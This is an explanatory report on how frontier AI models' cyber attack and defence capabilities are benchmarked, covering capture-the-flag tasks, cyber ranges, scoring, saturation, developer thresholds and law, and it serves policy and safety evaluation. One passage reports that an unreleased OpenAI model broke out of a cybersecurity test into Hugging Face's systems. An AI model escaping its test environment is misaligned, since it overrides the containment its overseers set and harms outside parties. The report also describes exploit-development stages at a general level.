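# Tracking what frontier AI can do in cyber attack and defence: public benchmarks, reproducibility and their use in policy

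## What AI cyber capability is and how it is tested

AI cyber capability is how well an AI model can attack or defend computer systems. It includes finding and exploiting weaknesses, moving through a network, detecting attacks and repairing the damage. The models are mostly general-purpose language models, which don't need to be built for hacking to be capable of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a model that became very good at computer security although its developer, the US company Anthropic, had not explicitly trained it for that. The paper attributes this skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Developers therefore cannot infer a new model's cyber capability from its training plan, and the model has to be tested.

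### Finding, exploiting, intruding, defending

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software that nobody pointed out beforehand. For example, someone reading an online shop's code might notice that the invoice page doesn't check who is asking, so a customer can see a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the address bar. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working way to misuse the software, such as a short program that collects every invoice in the shop. Multi-step intrusion means getting deeper into an organisation's systems through a series of steps, each of which may be unremarkable. An intruder might get a receptionist's password, read the shared drive, find the login for a backup server there, and use it to reach the payroll records. Defensive work covers both detecting intrusions and fixing weaknesses. A defender might notice that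 the receptionist's account logged in at three in the morning from another country, or add the missing check to the invoice page without locking out legitimate customers.

A model can have one cyber skill and lack another. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox web browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. A single score that averaged discovery and exploitation would have obscured this increase, which was the most important change. Even Mythos Preview had gaps between the two skills. For example, it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' machines separate but could not build a working exploit for it.

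Defenders use the same abilities. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) with Mythos Preview. The model flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. It also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

The vocabulary is not settled, which makes publications harder to compare. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, lists the skills an attacker needs. It calls the search for new flaws "vulnerability research", and keeps "vulnerability discovery and identification" for recognising that a system has a flaw others already know about. The list also includes gathering information on a target, writing malicious tools and staying hidden. It leaves out general planning,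 although Irregular grants that weak planning often holds models back. The list covers only practical skill, not knowledge. A model can explain a class of flaw correctly and still fail to find an example in real code.

### The parts of a capture-the-flag task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The standard task in security is capture-the-flag (CTF), a self-contained puzzle in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. It has five parts, and changing any of them can change the score.

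In an invented example, the *task text* reads: "A note-keeping website runs at this address. The administrator's private note contains the flag. Retrieve it." Adding a sentence that names the faulty page would make the puzzle much easier.

The *isolated environment* is a sealed-off copy of that website on the tester's own machine, with no internet access. This keeps the model from damaging anyone else's systems or looking up a published solution.

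A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started Anthropic's coding tool there, and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then read code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test it and wrote a report.

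The same model performs better with a better scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised a leading model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% as much text as the unimproved version needed. Testers call this kind of work elicitation, and a low score may be due to too little of it or to a weak model.

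The *token budget* caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write during one attempt. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the cap was 2.5 million tokens on the easier puzzles, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on simulated networks. On the networks, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. Such a result measures what a model can do within a given budget, and it shows the most the model can do only if performance has stopped improving as the budget increases.

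The last component is the *grader*, which in a CTF is a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with the flag. This takes little compute and requires no judgement, but it doesn't check how the model got its answer. Real software has no flag, so testers need another sign of success. Carlini and colleagues ran models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded each run's worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten separate targets.

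### From attempts to a score

The same model can solve a puzzle on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Testers therefore repeat each task. Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of four invented tasks:

| Task | Attempts that succeeded | Success rate | Solved at least once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | yes |
| B | 3 of 5 | 60% | yes |
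| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | yes |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | no |
| **Benchmark score** | 9 of 20 | **pass@1 = 45%** | **pass@5 = 75%** |

Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the expected success rate for a single attempt, which testers estimate by averaging over repeated attempts. Both scores in the table are correct and come from the same twenty attempts.

The gap between a model's average success rate and its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, grows with *k*. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task with *p* = 20%, that is 67% after five attempts and 99% after twenty. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% on every task that the model has any real chance of solving, so a pass@k figure is close to useless unless *k* is also given. For example, Irregular's *Assessing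 GPT-6 Astra*, a test of a model from the US developer OpenAI, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios, although the model solved nine of the ten at least once.

Whether pass@k or pass@1 is the better measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, so pass@k is the right measure, provided it is reported with the total cost of all the attempts. Carlini and colleagues give the costs of one such search, in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. Inside a company's live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, so pass@1 is closer to the right measure.

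Long tasks also allow partial credit. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must chain many steps to reach an objective. AISI builds its ranges from connected machines and services, and the attacker starts with access to the network. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. If only complete solutions counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that could not complete the first step.

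### When a test stops telling models apart

Cyber benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmarks no longer separate them. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, top scores on Cybench, a widely used public set of CTF tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, in OpenAI's own testing.

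A saturated test, on which models already score near the maximum, can hide a large difference between them. In Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the average success rate on short network-attack tasks rose only from 94% to 100% because there was little room left for improvement. On FrontierCyber, where models face real software and hardware with no planted flaw, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Similar scores do not always mean that a test is saturated. On tasks about evading detection, the two models scored 51% and 52%, well below the maximum, so the newer model seems to have been no better at these tasks.

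AI models can solve a harder test sooner than its builders expect. AISI spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. The two newer models can still be ranked by time and cost, though no longer by success rate: the median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

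### Who does the testing

Developers test their models first and with the fullest access, and they publish the results in the system card that accompanies a new model. They also have the most at stake, because a high score helps advertise the model and a low one makes it easier to release.

AISI, founded in 2023 as part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had tested more than 30 leading systems within about two years. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST, it is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the assessments it is known for appeared under the name CAISI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads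 the US government's unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, including assessments of Chinese models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports.

Irregular works with AI developers, keeps its tasks private and publishes summary results. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles scores from many benchmarks and tracks the trends. University groups built many of the public tests, including Cybench from Stanford and CyberGym from Berkeley. Anthropic cited CyberGym when it announced Mythos Preview.

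Outside testers are not fully independent of the companies, however they are funded. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that only OpenAI could supply, a pre-release copy without the safeguards (refusals and filters) that keep ordinary users from getting help with cyber attacks.

### From chat questions to simulated networks

In 2023 testers mostly assessed models by asking them questions in a chat window. AISI moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and late that year the best models solved fewer than one in ten apprentice-level tasks, which are meant for someone with under a year's experience. By the end of 2025 they solved about half. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025; a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level. Even an expert-level task tests one skill at a time, while a real attack takes dozens of steps, so AISI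 built ranges that simulate whole attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range called The Last Ones, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a way in planted by its builders. Another range, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Both models named in that title had solved it by 1 December.

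For most of those three years the results interested mainly specialists, until Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It instead gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became common (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Exploit development weighed heavily in the decision. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's testers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble those into a complete one.

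Anthropic had held back a commercial product largely because of its own security tests, and was discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Banks, software maintainers and governments had reason to question the tests but mostly could not check them. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing them would have let attackers exploit them. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some findings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets the company prove later that it held that exact document in April, but in the meantime it cannot show that the flaw is serious. As evidence of severity, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

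AISI's evaluation the same month was a partial outside check. It covered puzzles and simulated networks, but not the flaws in real software on which Anthropic had based its case. Researchers still disagree about how large an advance the model was. Anthropic made the restricted access a standing arrangement in October 2026, when it opened a three-tier programme for vetted security professionals. The US government now designates any model above a classified threshold of cyber capability a "covered frontier model".

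## Deciding which decisions the measurements should serve

In April 2026 Anthropic used its test results for Mythos Preview to decide whether to sell the model, which organisations should get it early and what to tell governments. Those decisions need different measurements. A company considering a release needs to know whether its model exceeds some level of danger. A hospital planning its software updates needs to know how many months it has before attackers get an equally good model, which it can't work out from a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles. Anyone setting up a tracking programme should write down the decisions before picking the tests.

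The table gives a rough specification for five common decisions. The entries are judgements, since *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of experts by the US National Academies, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating these capabilities.

| Decision | Quantity needed | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and safeguards | A level: could the model be above the threshold? | Enough to rule the threshold out | Days, repeatedly during training |
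| Legal assessment and disclosure | A level, with the method documented | Enough for a regulator to check | By release day, then on a schedule |
| Early access for defenders | The gap between the new model and what attackers already have | Rough, but separate for each skill | Weeks before general release |
| Public warning | A level, or a sudden jump | Low | Days |
| Preparing for open-weight models | The gap in months, and the rate of change | Within a month or two | After each major release |

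### Developers' thresholds

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards once a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automatically carrying out entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws, which roughly means flaws useful in a real attack. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if, given tools, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, often because the software's maker doesn't know about it. A model is also Critical if it can "devise and execute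 end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs tight security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI committed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares member companies' thresholds as of January 2026. Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and its examples included new chains of zero-day exploits. Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" described a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using the model.

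Anthropic's sentence comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, according to its published version history. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the early versions tied each capability level to required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, has been in force since 8 July and is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. OpenAI's wording may also change soon. The company said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A tracking programme should record the version and date of any threshold it uses.

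Words like "sufficient" and "significantly" leave a lot to the company's discretion. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise the frameworks for this and for their baselines. Many companies compare a new model with existing AI models, so a series of slightly more dangerous releases can keep raising the total risk without any one of them looking alarming. More exact wording is possible. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's 2023 draft specified a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped that number.

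### The tests behind the thresholds

The three developers' thresholds don't include a test or a passing score. The Frontier Model Forum lists public benchmarks that its members have cited in their model reports: CVE-Bench for OpenAI, CyberGym and Cybench for Anthropic, and SWE-bench Verified for all three. SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark listed for Google DeepMind, measures how well a model repairs ordinary software bugs. The list is incomplete, and companies also use private tests, but it shows how much a company has to infer to judge from its scores whether a model has reached its threshold.

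The Forum's members largely agree on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. CTFs and cyber ranges, in which the model works alone, give evidence about the second danger. To measure how much a model helps novices, testers need a controlled trial in which some people get the model and others get only ordinary tools such as a search engine. None of the benchmarks above is such a trial, so a programme that tracks only their scores will have little evidence about the first danger.

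The Forum's report advises companies to combine several evaluations, because a single one is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests concentrating on the bottlenecks in an attack, such as finding a new zero-day or moving between machines inside a network, and checking whether the model does much better at them than existing tools. It also describes testing before safeguards are added, after they are added, and close to release. The report does not specify which combination of results would be enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

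OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of such a judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and had built working exploits. Unlike a percentage score on a puzzle set, that evidence bears directly on the wording of the threshold.

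OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical, so in August an upper limit on Astra's ability was more useful than a best estimate. Waiting for a precise estimate would have taken more than three weeks. The measurement also couldn't wait for the end of training, because earlier in the summer another unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a two-week pause in part of its training to that incident and to the early evidence on Astra. New monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

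A developer can also avoid needing precise measurements by assuming the worst. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company would plan as though every new model could be High. Under that policy, it matters little whether a model is slightly above or below the High threshold. But safeguards that a model didn't need may hinder its legitimate users.

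### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in all three places. The laws generally let the developer set the threshold, then require it to publish or report what it did.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. This risk includes lowering the barriers for attackers and automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, evaluate each model and give the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. They must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, so they need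 to measure the trend in capability as well as its current level. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, sets out tiers for the same four risks.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, every three months by default. Developers choose their own thresholds, so the law is looser than Jackson and colleagues suggest when they describe it as requiring measurable thresholds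 that automatically trigger safeguards. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This leaves a gap, because the cyber clause does not cover a model that helps a human criminal carry out the same attack.

New York's RAISE Act has been signed and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and it too requires large developers to publish a framework and assess catastrophic risks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days in most cases.

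These duties set deadlines and a documentation standard for a tracking programme. A score that arrives a week after release is too late for the model report. The deadlines are a reason to keep a fixed set of tests that staff can run quickly, alongside slower expert work.

### Defenders, warnings and the time before others catch up

Early access is worth giving when a new model can do something that attackers' current tools can't. A rough estimate of that gap is enough. If a model finds ten times as many serious flaws as anything on the market, it hardly matters whether the true figure is eight or twelve. It matters more to measure the gap separately for different kinds of software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic's early-access programme mainly included companies that make ordinary business software. The big makers of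 industrial control equipment, whose products run power grids and water plants, seemed to be absent. Mythos Preview also failed to complete AISI's simulated industrial network. Tests that cover only browsers and operating systems can't show whether an electricity company should get access next.

Finding flaws early helps only if someone fixes them. IAPS cites a survey of 150 industrial operators in which only 15% installed security fixes at least monthly. Attackers are much quicker. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The length of an early-access period should therefore depend on how long repairs take, which no test of the model can measure.

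Public warnings need speed more than precision. In its announcement of 7 August, OpenAI gave no score but still told other companies and governments that a model of this kind was coming. A false alarm mostly damages a programme's credibility, and the programme can limit that damage by stating its uncertainty and when it will report again. A 30% chance that a model is dangerous might be enough to justify a warning, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

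Preparation is the decision most sensitive to error. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders have a possibly temporary advantage. The window narrows as other developers, including those who release open-weight models, catch up. IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. Suppose the same lag applies to open-weight models and to hacking. If testing and publication take one month, writing the fixes takes three and operators take another three to install them, the work takes all seven months. If the true lag is five months, those operators spend two months exposed to attackers with the new capability.

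Planners also need the rate of change to convert a gap in scores into a gap in time. Open-weight models 20 points behind today's best score will reach it in five months if they gain 4 points a month, and in ten months if they gain 2.

### How a simple trigger rule fails

Officials and executives like rules such as "act if the score exceeds X" because they are hard to dispute afterwards. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model solves more than 60% of a 40-task benchmark, or at least 25 tasks, with one attempt at each. Assume for simplicity that every task is equally hard for the model and that the attempts are independent.

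A model whose true success rate is 55% should not trigger the rule, but by luck it will score 25 or more about 21% of the time. A model with a true rate of 65% should trigger it, but will fall short about 30% of the time. If the company tests five versions of the 55% model during training, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards can exploit the same randomness by running the 65% model three times and reporting the lowest score, which will fall below the threshold about two times in three.

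Using 400 tasks instead of 40 reduces both error rates to about 2%. Making ten attempts at each of the original 40 tasks would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but would not correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

The company could instead apply the safeguards unless the result rules out a true rate of 60% or more, using the usual 5% error rate. On the 40-task test, a model would then have to solve 18 or fewer tasks to avoid the safeguards. On the 400-task test, it could solve up to 223, or about 56%. Under this rule, the developer bears the burden of a small test's uncertainty, so it has a reason to pay for a larger one. OpenAI took a similar approach, in words rather than numbers, when it "could not rule out" the Critical level.

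The opposite rule, which requires proof of danger before anyone acts, can be impossible to trigger. Suppose a regulator will act only when it is 95% confident that a model's true success rate exceeds 90%, and the test has ten tasks. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% would solve all ten about 35% of the time, so even a perfect score can't give the regulator that confidence. Even if the model solved every task, the test would need at least 29 of them.

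Saturation causes errors that a larger sample can't fix. Suppose the rule is to act if a new model beats its predecessor by ten points. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular's short network-attack tasks could not have triggered this rule, because Sol was already within six points of the maximum score. On FrontierCyber, the gain was 23 points, which would have triggered it easily. A fixed cut-off has a similar problem if some tasks are broken. If eight tasks in a hundred have no valid solution, the highest legitimate score is 92%, so a cut-off of 95% will never be reached.

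When a test is saturated, every new leading model will pass a low cut-off. On Cybench, a warning threshold of 75% would now flag nearly every leading model, whether or not it was more dangerous than the last one, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Jackson and colleagues object to yes-or-no cut-offs in general, because these cut-offs discard information about how likely the danger is. They propose using Bayesian networks instead, which are diagrams of linked variables. Each variable has a set of possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the variables that feed into it. When new evidence arrives, the probabilities change throughout the network.

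An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose testers start with a 30% probability that a model can attack well-defended targets. A model with this ability would pass a certain benchmark 90% of the time. One without it would pass 30% of the time, perhaps because the answers leaked into its training data. The model passes, and the probability that it has the ability becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%.

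Experts then spend a week with the model and get it to exploit an unknown flaw in a hardened product. They would expect this result 70% of the time from a model with the ability and 10% of the time from one without it. The same calculation now gives a 90% probability that the model has the ability. The expert result changes the estimate more than the benchmark result did, because a model without the ability is much less likely to produce it by accident.

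The network can also include safeguards. Suppose a model with the ability has a 20% probability of leading to a serious attack within a year if anyone can use it, and 5% if only vetted customers can. For a model without the ability, the probability is 1% either way. The overall risk is then about 18% with open access and 5% with restricted access. A decision-maker can use those numbers more easily than a benchmark score, and anyone who disagrees can point to the input they think is wrong.

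The inputs are the weak part of this method. The calculation above assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once the model's ability is known. If the experts chose the same software that the benchmark uses, the network would count one fact twice unless someone added a link between them. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other problems: data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products, and somebody has to keep revising the network. Their own example, on phishing emails, identifies variables and possible sources of data but does not provide a tested network that could be used to decide on a release. For now the method is best suited to finding out which assumption matters most. In the example above, a better estimate of how much vetting customers reduces attacks would be worth paying for.

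Even a perfect network would not show how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society. In practice, a benchmark may settle it by default. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) warn that benchmarks can become "*de facto* policy instruments". They base the warning partly on US rules that used computing power as a stand-in for danger. The Commerce Department issued an export rule based on that measure in January 2025, and within four months announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials had never properly defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so the debate turned into a negotiation about trade.

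The same could happen to a cyber benchmark. Researchers build it to compare models, companies cite it because it is available, and a regulator then writes its score into a rule. By then, developers have a reason to train for the test, and a few researchers' choice of tasks has become a public standard. Gupta and Reddie want the testing bodies to be independent of the companies, with outside researchers and civil society able to challenge their choices, although they concede that central testing could favour whoever has access to it. They also want each benchmark to come with a statement of what it measures and what it leaves out. A tracking programme can do this from the start by publishing, next to each score, which decisions it is fit to inform and when it expires, for example once the best model passes 90%.

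## Choosing tasks for attack and defence

A score can inform a decision only if the tasks require the skill that the decision depends on. The name of a cyber benchmark is a poor guide to the skill it tests, because most tests give the model something it would otherwise have to work out. This may be a description of the flaw, an input that already crashes the program, or even the official patch. Anyone choosing a test should first check what the model receives and what it has to produce.

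The table compares seven well-known attack tests. Many of the details come from the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gathered results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

| Test | Task | Size | Scoring | Does it still separate leading models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve competition puzzles | 40 puzzles | Flag or nothing | No |
| CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of a known flaw | 1,507 flaws | Crash or nothing | Barely |
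| CVE-Bench | Break into a web application | 40 applications | Any one of eight outcomes, or nothing | Hard to tell, because testers run different versions |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser flaw into full control | 41 flaws | 16-step ladder | Not at the very top, but open-weight models have room left |
| ExploitGym | Turn a crash into running unauthorised code | 898 flaws | All or nothing | Yes, as of May 2026 |
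| The Last Ones (AISI) | Take over a simulated company network | 32 steps | Average steps completed | Less since April 2026, when a model first finished it |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Attack a simulated industrial control system | 7 steps | Average steps completed | Yes, as of June 2026 |

### From puzzles to networks

Cybench takes its puzzles from four professional-level competitions that were recent in 2024. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it, but it is still an easy way to check the test setup. If a leading model suddenly solves only 60% of Cybench, the scaffold is probably broken.

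CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. The model gets a description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair. It must write an input that crashes this version but not the repaired one. This takes careful code reading, but it doesn't test discovery, because the description points to the flaw, or exploit development, because a crash alone gives an attacker no control. Scores have risen fast. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed 28.9% as the best result in February. By June, Epoch AI had recorded 74% for Claude Opus 4.6 and suspected that the benchmark was essentially saturated.

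In CVE-Bench, the model attacks web applications with known flaws. It succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading private files or gaining extra privileges. OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 applications and withholds the source code and the description of the flaw, so the model has to find the flaw first. Zhuo and colleagues list a best academic score of 12.5%, which isn't comparable with OpenAI's scores.

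Two benchmarks from May 2026 cover exploit development. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description, the source code and the official repair, and it faces the same V8 protections that Chrome users have. The 16 steps of the ladder fall into five tiers:

- reaching the faulty code (2 steps)
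- triggering the flaw (3 steps)
- gaining some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to contain attacks (4 steps)
- reading and changing memory outside the sandbox (5 steps)
- redirecting the program and running the attacker's own code (2 steps)

The grader tests each claimed ability by experiment. For example, to check whether the model's code can read memory, the grader hides a random number in memory and requires the code to return it, then repeats the check with new numbers so that a model can't pass by printing a likely answer. Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models in the test, only GPT-5.5 did so, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own coding tool.

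GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score, so ExploitBench can't measure any further progress at the top. Open-weight models score much lower. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested two of them on all 41 flaws. Both averaged about 3 of the 16 steps when they could stop at any point, and about 5 when the software kept prompting them to continue.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of targets, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must make the target run unauthorised code, which gives it access to a flag. Old software often has other flaws that are easier to exploit, so an AI judge also checks which one the model used. To test two such judges, experts labelled 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts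 on all 58 and the other on 56.

In ExploitGym's default setting, which turns off standard protections, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120, with two hours per task. When Wang and colleagues reran the successes with protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. ExploitGym's default score is therefore better evidence of how many kinds of flaw a model can handle, and ExploitBench of whether it can beat a well-defended target.

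AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with 10 million tokens each. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three. Mythos Preview at first failed to finish Cooling Tower but has since completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI.

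### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

All-or-nothing scores can't rank models that never finish a task, as with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. A programme seeking early warning therefore needs to measure partial progress. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, counts only complete runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on it. On ExploitBench, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ever took full control, but the benchmark's ladder also records partial results, and Opus 4.7 gained some control of memory on 12 flaws while Haiku did so on none.

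The trouble with partial credit is that the steps aren't equally hard or equally dangerous. AISI's best run on The Last Ones in that study completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps would have taken a human expert about 6 of an estimated 14 hours, or 43%. (AISI's April evaluation put the whole range at 20 hours, so the human estimate is also uncertain.)

Averaging can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model triggers all 41 flaws on ExploitBench but gets no further, completing 5 of the 16 steps on each for a score of 31%. A second model takes full control on 12 flaws and makes no progress on the other 29, for a score of 29%. An attacker would much rather have the second model. Publishing the number of flaws on which a model reached each tier, and reporting full control separately from the average, would fix this.

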